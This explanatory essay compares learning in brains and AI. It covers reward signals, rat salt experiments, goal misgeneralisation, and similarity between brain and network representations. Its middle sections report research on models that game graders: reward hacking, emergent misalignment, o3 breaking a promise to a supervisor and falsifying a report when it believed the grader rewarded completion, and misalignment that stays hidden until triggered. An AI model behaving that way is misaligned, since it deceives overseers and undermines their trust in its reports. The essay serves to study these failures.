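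Francioni and colleagues looked for neuron-specific teaching signals in their mice, not for this bias. In a conference poster, *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025) fit a three-factor rule to changes in the motor cortex during such a task. This seems to support reward-based learning, though the third factor could also carry an error.

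### Data, learning during use, and forgetting

The differences are much easier to see at the level of the whole system, and the largest is the amount of data. Alibaba trained its first Qwen3 language models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The ratio is several hundred thousand to one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the child also sees, touches and acts on the world, while the model is expected to handle over a hundred languages and most school subjects. But neither difference comes close to explaining the whole gap.

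Animals also learn throughout their lives, whereas a language model is normally trained first and used afterwards. No current AI learns fully continuously, according to an essay in *Asterisk* by one of the researchers who proposed in 2016 that the brain has many cost functions. A model can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This changes the network's activity but not its weights, so the model can't use the new skill in another conversation unless someone supplies the same text again.

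One reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one skill ruins another. This happened on a small scale in the staircase lamp network, where an update for one row spoiled the answers for two others because all the rows shared weights. Developers usually deal with this by mixing old examples with new ones. The brain may do something similar when the hippocampus replays past experience, an idea that DeepMind borrowed for its 2013 Atari-playing system. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman contrasts catastrophic forgetting with what happens to human skills, which may fade over time but don't suddenly vanish.

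None of these differences shows that the brain uses another update rule. A network could keep running gradient descent while in use. Forgetting depends on the order of the data and on how much the tasks share weights. It may also depend on the rule, as Song and colleagues' bear example suggests, but we cannot separate these causes by comparing whole systems.

### Training signals built in by evolution

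The *Asterisk* essay divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and describes training signals as the least explored. It draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with very little knowledge, like a network with random weights, and learns about the world through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes. It produces innate reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

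The reward signals have to come from intermediate things, such as warmth, food, play and company, because survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything. These signals differ between species, but on this account squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other through much the same mechanism.

It is hard to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to a concept that isn't built into it. For example, people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no gene encodes "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular innate response, such as goosebumps, crying or flight, from what the cortex is currently representing. If the neurons that represent "admired scientist" help predict the response,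 their connection to the predictor strengthens. This is how an innate circuit can come to react to a learned idea.

There is some evidence for parts of this picture, though the essay calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". A disproportionate share of the cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would fit with evolution having put most of its detailed instructions there, but those regions also regulate breathing, hormones and body temperature, which could need many cell types anyway. Songbirds provide better evidence. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how well each note matches the memory. These error signals shut off when the bird sings to a mate, so its reward depends on both what it has learned and what it is doing.

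### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The best-known experiment on how innate needs and learned predictions combine comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, 12 rats got a squirt in the mouth of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They soon turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came out before sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled the lever. Nothing was delivered after a third lever appeared.

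After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, though pressing it had never done anything. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

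The rats had never liked the taste of strong salt, so no past reward could have taught them to approach the lever. Temporal-difference learning with a single stored value therefore fails to explain why they approached it. If the salt lever's value has settled at −1, it stays at −1 until the rat tastes salt again in its new state. A policy gradient fails for the same reason. Adding the body's state as an input would not help by itself, because that input was always zero in training, and the delta rule does not change the weight of an input that is zero.

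Planning ahead does not automatically solve the problem either. A rat could remember that the lever means salt, imagine the salt, and judge how good it would be. But Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a model built only from experience would contain only bad memories of strong salt. Planning would work if the rat could apply its real reward function to an imagined outcome, as a Go program can apply the rules of Go to a position that has not yet arisen. Byrnes doubts that brains can do this. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an early post that he has since marked as deprecated, he argues that the real reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and several brain regions, so an animal could hardly compute it for a hypothetical case.

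A small change to temporal-difference learning does work. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, let the animal learn a separate value $V_i$ for each type of reward, then add them up using weights $m_i$ that depend on its current needs:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i\,V_i(s)$$

Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the sugar lever one unit of sugar. Normally the weight for salt is −1 and the weight for sugar is +1, so the salt lever is worth −1 and the sugar lever +1. In a salt-starved rat the weight for salt becomes +1, so the salt lever is now worth +1 without any new learning. The sugar lever is still worth +1 and the control lever 0.

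| Algorithm | What it has stored about the salt lever | First response when salt-starved |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning, one value | It is bad | Avoids |
| Policy gradient | Approach is unlikely | Avoids |
| Planning with remembered rewards | Salt follows, and salt was bad | Avoids |
| Planning with access to the real reward function | Salt follows | Approaches |
| Separate values weighted by need | How much salt follows | Approaches |

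Another algorithm, the successor representation, stores how often each situation leads to every other, and can also adjust at once if given the new rewards. Millidge and colleagues think this and planning are too complicated to be the whole explanation, because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adapt their behaviour to their bodily needs. Their own model predicts that different dopamine neurons respond to different types of reward. They found signs of this in old recordings of only 19 neurons in one monkey.

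Byrnes's current account, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), is broadly similar. The learning subsystem predicts salt whatever the rat's condition, and an innate circuit in the steering subsystem evaluates that prediction as good if the body lacks salt. He contrasts this with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the sugar-water lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

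Both sets of rats had an innate need and a learned prediction, but only the first set combined them. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuit responds only to what is about to happen. In the salt experiment, the squirt came the moment the lever withdrew, whereas in the other the rat had to press the lever, walk to a container and open a flap. Related results support him, since rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever for food but didn't go to the container to collect it. The flexibility seen in the salt experiment may therefore be quite narrow.

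The salt experiment rules out the simplest reward-learning algorithms as a full account of the rats' behaviour. It is sometimes also treated as evidence that animals do not learn as machines do, but the rats still had to learn that the lever meant salt, and they could have done so by correcting prediction errors. *Reward Bases* reproduces the result with an ordinary temporal-difference rule, so the difference lies in what the rule learns to predict and what the animal then does with the prediction.

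### Which human process is training like?

O'Reilly thinks the processes are alike, and his argument rests partly on the record of gradient descent in AI. In *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, he notes that no other method has replaced it and suggests that it may be a uniquely efficient way to search a huge space of possible weights. If so, natural selection would tend to favor something like it. The argument is weaker because some operations that are easy for computers are hard for brains. For example, a computer can copy a weight from one place to another with almost no effort, but synapses cannot.

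Geoffrey Hinton spent much of his career trying to work out how the brain might approximate backpropagation, but since 2023 he has argued that backpropagation may be the better algorithm. Language models know far more facts than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. This is consistent with the brain's ability to learn from less data, because brains and language models are solving different problems. A person has about 100 trillion synapses and has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, which is 100,000 synapses per second of experience. The largest of the Qwen3 models released in April 2025 has 235 billion weights and was trained on about 150 tokens per weight. Backpropagation may therefore be good at storing a lot of data in few connections without being good at learning from little data with many connections.

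Richard Sutton objects that a model trained to predict text learns what people wrote, whereas an animal acts and finds out what happens. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but the objection is weaker for the reward training that follows, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Even then, the reward usually comes from people or from programs they wrote.

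Buckman argues that gradient descent should be compared to evolution rather than to learning within a person's lifetime, which he thinks more closely resembles in-context learning. Both evolution and training are slow, use enormous amounts of data and produce something that can then learn quickly. Under certain assumptions, the average change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. The analogy would explain how children learn from so little data, since they would start with the results of a very long training run.

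However, it has trouble with memory, because a person's lifetime learning changes synapses and can last for decades, while in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Buckman also raises the difficulty that language models already have more parameters than human DNA could hold. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at the usual precision, about 85 times as much. A commenter replies that the useful core of a model is probably much smaller than its weight count. But the genome would still have well under a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's synapses, so it cannot specify their strengths individually. Evolution could have supplied the wiring plan, learning rules and reward signals, as Byrnes proposes, but most synapse strengths must come from a source other than the genome.

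## What reward leaves open about a trained system's goals

A reward signal, whether it comes from genes or a programmer, scores only what a system does, and systems with different goals can do the same things. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts litter in a bin. Once the robot does this reliably, it may be a task-seeker, whose goal is to have litter in the bin. It may instead be a proxy-seeker, whose goal is something that accompanied success in training, such as a clear floor, or a reward-seeker, whose goal is to have the button pressed.

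| Situation | Task-seeker | Proxy-seeker (clear floor) | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with the trainer watching | Bins the litter | Bins the litter | Bins the litter |
| A cupboard is nearer than the bin | Bins the litter | Hides it in the cupboard | Bins the litter |
| The trainer has gone home | Bins the litter | Bins the litter | Leaves the litter |
| The button is within reach | Bins the litter | Bins the litter | Presses the button |

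All three robots earn the same reward in training. The policy-gradient update contains the action and the reward but no term for a goal, so it strengthens whatever computation produced the action. An observer who has seen only the training is no better off. For two possible goals $A$ and $B$ and the training behaviour $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

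If both goals predict the behaviour perfectly, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. The answer then depends on which goal the network learns more easily, as it did for the unit that relied on a switch's click.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. They trained it with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.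 They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

The failure would not show in the success rate alone, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

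When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. In those levels, running past the coin earns nothing, so training distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the right-hand side. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

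This remedy sometimes requires more variation in training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

Even "the agent wants to reach the end" was too simple a description. The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, and it went through all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies even though they share most of their network.

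A tendency to move right also may not count as a "goal". Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a system's path, one in which it is heading for some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule linking what it sees to what it does. On a small grid, paths to an outdated target were about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation. The rule explanation was better for a system that had memorised one route and wandered randomly elsewhere. But the researchers generated these paths by hand, and the calculation is impractical for a network like the one that played CoinRun.

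CoinRun can distinguish task-seekers from proxy-seekers, but not from reward-seekers, which would also collect the coin wherever it was. More varied training can't distinguish reward-seekers from task-seekers either if the reward is always correct, because a competent reward-seeker gets full reward in every training case.

### Does reward create a desire for reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training a capable AI system on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward, though many people expected it to. In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without using a model of the consequences of its actions.

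In these methods, the reward changes the weights only after the action. The mouse at the junction, for example, chose according to $\theta$ alone. Turner also uses the example of a robot that clears up rubbish. The reward strengthens the computations that were active when the robot cleared up the rubbish, and these were presumably about rubbish. It can also strengthen computations about reward, but only if they already existed and helped produce the action. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would reinforce pressing it and eventually lead the robot to neglect the rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

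Training selects for policies that earn reward, but Turner argues that these policies need not pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the rewarded target is the only red object around, training selects just as much for reaching red objects. Certain algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but Turner notes that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

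Reinforcement learning does not by definition produce systems that seek reward. How often it does so in practice seems to depend on whether computations about reward are present when training starts and whether they lead to more reward than the alternatives.

Systems that plan are the clearest exception to Turner's argument. A Go program that searches ahead for winning moves pursues what its reward measures. People also imagine outcomes before they act, so on a strict reading the argument does not cover them, although Turner uses people as examples.

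The restriction to model-free methods is also weaker than it looks, because a model-free method can train a network that infers where the reward is. Suppose a network without memory learns to choose the left of two levers. If the rewarded lever changes after training, the network keeps choosing the left. But a network that can remember past rewards, trained while the levers are swapped many times, can learn to follow the reward even after its weights are frozen. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one does so 20% of the time, and the network's past experience makes it 99% likely that the left lever is good. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so four failures in a row on the left turn odds of 99 to 1 in its favour into about 2.6 to 1 against, and the network should switch. Its choices now depend on reward, or at least on the reports of reward in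 its input.

Turner's robot learns about rubbish before it learns about reward. Language models raise a different difficulty because they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI systems before their reward training begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that such models may already have thoughts about reward when reward training starts, which the training could then strengthen, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

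Selection by developers might also favour reward-seeking. Developers try many training methods and keep those that produce high scores. When the grader makes no mistakes, a task-seeker can score as well as a reward-seeker, so this selection does not solve the identification problem. But if the grader rewards the wrong thing in 10 of 100 tasks, a perfect task-seeker scores 90 and a perfect reward-seeker scores 100. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, adds that finding out what the grader rewards is a single strategy that works in many different environments. Turner had already allowed that broad training might strengthen reward-related thinking more than the thinking specific to any one task.

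### When exploits pay

Reward hacking is common, but it may not show that models seek reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Turner replies that people use "reward hacking" both for meeting the letter of a task in an unintended way, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem, and for pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly all the cases observed so far are of the first kind, which a proxy-seeker that aims for passed tests would also produce. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model could change its own reward function and did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

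Turner's argument predicts low rates of tampering, but such rates are weaker evidence about whether a model seeks reward by giving graders what they want without tampering. Turner accepts that nobody had good data on this kind of reward-seeking. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs behave. It may also be seeking reward as a means to another goal.

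Training a model on exploitable tasks can also affect its behaviour outside those tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment that used coding environments from the company's real training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews this work and reports that the researchers also trained the model on synthetic documents, and that they found strong and consistent misbehaviour beyond the exploits. Højmark and colleagues interpret the result as models learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task.

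That may be part of it, but a pure reward-seeker has nothing to gain from misbehaving where misbehaviour earns no reward. The result seems to fit a proxy-seeker better, if the proxy is as broad as being the kind of system that cheats. Work by Betley and colleagues (2025), described in the same review, supports this. They trained models to imitate insecure code, and these models also became broadly misaligned, for example giving malicious advice, although their training involved no reward.

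Changing how the training instructions describe the exploit gives a cleaner comparison. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is requested. The model can then take the same kind of action and receive the same reward, but Højmark and colleagues report that less misbehaviour spreads to other situations. They attribute this to a smaller gap between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards. The policy gradient allows for such an effect because it raises the probability of a rewarded action given the preceding text. Rewarding the model for cheating can therefore strengthen its tendency to follow instructions if it was told to cheat, but must strengthen some other tendency if cheating went against the instructions.

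This again favours the proxy-seeker, since a system that cared only about reward would not need permission. It also shows that rewards and actions together do not determine what a model learns. It is less certain whether the method removes the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common interventions can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

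The misbehaviour doesn't always spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* describes an experiment that used only reinforcement learning. The model learned exploits that depended on the context, and it sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. It generalised very little otherwise, except that it tried to get success or reward where this was fairly easy. We would expect this from either a weak reward-seeker or a proxy-seeker that aims for visible signs of success. The synthetic documents in Anthropic's experiment may explain why its results were different, but this comparison can't establish that.

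### Models that think about their grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the model reasoned more and more about how its answers would be graded or monitored. OpenAI's version of the post reports that this happened in games as well as in tests of alignment and ability.

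A critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions some of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples. One comes from a dataset designed to test what models know about their own situation, where thoughts about grading are hardly surprising. The post also quotes their statements that successful reward hacking remained very rare and that reasoning about grading is not harmful in itself. A task-seeker with unclear instructions might also reason about how its work will be judged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study therefore shows that models have thoughts about grading that training could strengthen, which answers part of Turner's 2022 argument, but it doesn't support any one of the three goals over the others.

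Højmark and colleagues went further by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Their method works like this:

1. They write thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The documents describe what each party likes and never show an AI acting on it.
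2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The two authorities must conflict. If the model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style assuming that users like it too. Models did reason this way in early trials without a conflict.

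The researchers first used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to test four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more often. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply learned more from the documents.

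A more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
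|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test with a known grader could have made it look like the better model. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

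The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on exploitable coding tasks. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned something more general than a particular exploit.

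Of all these experiments, this one most clearly supports the reward-seeker explanation. Højmark and colleagues also cite a supporting finding by Anthropic. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

These results warrant caution. The trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The fictional documents might have changed more about the models than the intended belief. The researchers also had to revise their procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The versions of o3 they tested had received no safety training. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that the released o3 scored lower and suggests later safety training as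 the reason.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The result does not meet this definition either. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task, and the choice of quotation marks had no effect on whether the code worked. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they do not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim. By their definition, the late version of o3 was a reward-seeker to a considerable degree. They did not test whether it would have given up the task for the reward.

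### People and their reward signals

Turner's best evidence that reward can shape a mind without becoming its goal comes from people. The taste of pizza triggers reward signals in the brain and makes future visits to the pizza shop more likely. But a person eating pizza with friends is mostly thinking about the friends, the shop and the food, and comes to value them. Most people do not set out to maximise the signal by any means available, and their attachment to friends or dogs gives them a reason not to. Turner admits that the separation between reward and goals is incomplete, since he thinks most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

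In the symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) tries to explain how reward and goals can differ. In theories of learning, reward has to be both a simple innate signal that updates the brain's estimates of value and what the person is ultimately trying to get. If the innate signal is the goal, then love and science are only means of triggering it, and the ideal life consists of pressing a button that produces it. If the reward is instead people's considered goals, the theory has to explain how people learned those goals, when learning already requires something to aim at.

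De Font-Reaulx proposes that the signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. The light that reaches the retina helps us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree. In the same way, a reward signal updates our estimate of how good something is without being the good thing. Let $u$ be the basic value of what has just happened and $o$ the signal that the brain receives. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values if the signal is right on average:

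$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid \text{what happened}\,] = u$$

If the reward signal is systematically wrong, learning goes wrong too. Suppose that basic value tracks healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. A sweet with no nutritional value then gets a high estimate, and eating more sweets will not correct it. Reflection can correct it; for example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. On this view, pressing a button that triggers the signal in the brain is like deliberately creating an optical illusion. The signal would be equally strong whatever the true value, so for someone who knows about the button, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the signal should not change their estimate.

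The proposal explains why a person can enjoy a reward and still distrust it. It explains less well where the target comes from. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation, and says that nothing in the outside world needs to correspond to it. But the same history of signals could be evidence for many different quantities, such as health, pleasure or social approval, so the identification problem also applies to a person's basic value. The proposal also has to treat compulsive behaviour, such as endless scrolling on a phone, as a failure to allow for misleading evidence, but some of this behaviour may come from a desire for the signal itself.

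The comparison between people and AI shows that a system can learn from reward without making reward its only goal, but it is much weaker evidence about the goals of a particular model. A person's reward signals come from innate circuits, vary with bodily needs and continue throughout life, whereas a language model's reward usually stops when training ends. A child also forms attachments long before hearing about reward systems, while a language model has read about graders before it receives any reward.

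De Font-Reaulx suggests that a rational AI that treated reward as evidence would not try to manufacture it. The honesty experiment gives some idea of whether a model treats reward this way. An agent that used the grader's verdict as evidence of what its developers want should give the verdict little weight after learning that they want the opposite. The late version of o3 mostly followed the grader anyway.

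## What similar representations do and do not show

Robots with different goals can behave identically in training, which is a reason to examine what happens inside them. Researchers have compared the internal activity of brains and networks on a large scale and often find similar patterns. These similarities do not establish that similar learning produced them, because different learning rules can produce the same patterns, and the standard comparison can give a perfect score to two systems that are built differently.

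### Fitting a model to a brain

The usual method starts by showing the same images to a person and a network. Researchers record the activity of the network's units for each image (a table $X$) and the responses at many points in the brain (a table $Y$). They then find the weights $W$ that best predict each brain response as a weighted sum of the units' activity:

$$\min_W\ \|Y-XW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

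The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights. Without it, a network with more units than there are images could fit almost any recording exactly. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to images that were not used in the fitting.

These scores can be low. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, the layers of the main vision model peaked at only about 0.08 on the magnetic recordings. Noise probably explains much of this, and the figure is an average over all the sensors. Still, a "match" in this field may be reliable without being close.

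A model can get a perfect score even if its units behave differently from the neurons they predict. Suppose one neuron in a brain encodes the size of an object, $a$, and another encodes its brightness, $b$. A model has two units that encode $a+b$ and $a-b$. Half the sum of the two units is $a$, and half their difference is $b$, so a linear map predicts both neurons perfectly for every new object. Yet neither unit behaves like either neuron. Silencing a unit or a neuron makes the difference clear, as the table shows for an object with size 3 and brightness 1.

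| System | Activity | Size read out | Brightness read out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Brain with its first neuron silenced | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model with its first unit silenced | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |

The map also runs only from the model to the brain, so the model would score just as high if it had a third unit for something the brain ignores.

### Evidence that representations converge

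By 2014 several groups, including Yamins and colleagues, had found that activity in deep networks partly resembled activity in the mammalian visual system, although nobody had designed the networks to mimic it. Raugel and colleagues tested eight vision models, some trained with labels, some on images alone and some on images with captions, and the activity of all eight predicted brain responses. When they trained one model from scratch, its scores for similarity to the brain rose during training, so the match does not come from the network's layout alone.

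In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis as the idea that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that as models improve, their representations should converge on its statistical structure, whatever kind of data they learned from. Huh and colleagues mentioned brains only briefly, as additional support.

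Researchers can compare a model of images with a model of text by checking which items each model places close together, even though they cannot compare the models unit by unit. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, they can find the ten photographs closest to each one in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then count how many of those captions belong to the ten photographs. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbors per photograph on average, so an average of two would be twenty times the chance level.

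Similarity increased with capability, but some of the increase came from the measurements. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the main criticism, which Gröger and colleagues made in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, and so can comparisons that combine many layers. For example, researchers who keep the best score from any pair of layers choose from 144 pairs when they compare two 12-layer models and 2,304 when they compare two 48-layer models. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry but remained in measures of neighbours.

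The models became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. One model might place "dog", "wolf" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another at 0, 5 and 11. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the first model puts dogs and wolves much closer together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. This leaves the narrower claim that better models are more similar in which things they place closest together.

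Agreement also does not establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based methods cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If horses trigger a certain brain state, and so do cows on a dark night, the state might mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". The unit that predicted a lamp from a switch and its click had the same ambiguity. Two networks that both relied on the click would agree perfectly while making the same errors.

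### A shared rule or a shared world

Brains and networks might converge because they learn by the same rule or because they learn from the same world. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formally states the idea behind the second explanation. Let $z$ be the state of the world, such as a dog running on a beach. A photograph is $g_1(z)$ and a caption is $g_2(z)$, where each $g$ is the process that turns the state into one kind of data. A system that gets good at predicting either kind of data probably has to recover something about $z$, however it learns.

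Different learning rules can produce the same representation. Some forms of Hebbian learning, for example, find the main pattern of variation in the input. If two equally variable inputs usually rise and fall together, a unit that learns by such a rule will encode their sum. A linear hidden unit trained by gradient descent to reconstruct both inputs will also encode their sum. Someone who saw only the trained units could not tell which rule had trained them.

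Comparing AI models with one another does little to show whether their representations are similar because of a shared learning rule or shared data, since nearly all of them learned by gradient descent and many learned from similar data. Comparisons with brains are more useful because brains may follow a different rule. Raugel and colleagues concluded from a mismatch between gradients and brain responses that brains and networks probably learn similar content by different mechanisms. Their evidence about the mechanism is weak, but a shared rule isn't needed to explain the similar content. Shared data therefore seems the better explanation, although similar tasks and similar layouts may also contribute. Shared data cannot fully explain the similarity, because networks can have very different internal representations even when they compute exactly the same thing.

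### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took the position of a pixel and gave its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next generation. The site set no target, and people arrived at the skull by choosing pictures they found interesting.

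The researchers rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also draw each hidden neuron's complete behaviour as a picture.

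| | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Appears only at the output |
| Hidden patterns | 24 distinct ones, some for the eyes, nose or mouth | A patchwork of far more |
| Changing a single weight | Often changes one feature, such as the height of the mouth | Distorts the whole skull |

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, which could make a network worse at handling unfamiliar cases and learning new things.

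One objection is that the trained network may contain the same tidy features in mixed form, like the model that encoded $a+b$ and $a-b$. The researchers looked for such mixtures with a standard statistical method and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the evolved network's still varied in meaningful ways, which answers the objection well for these networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) takes up the hypothesis and makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

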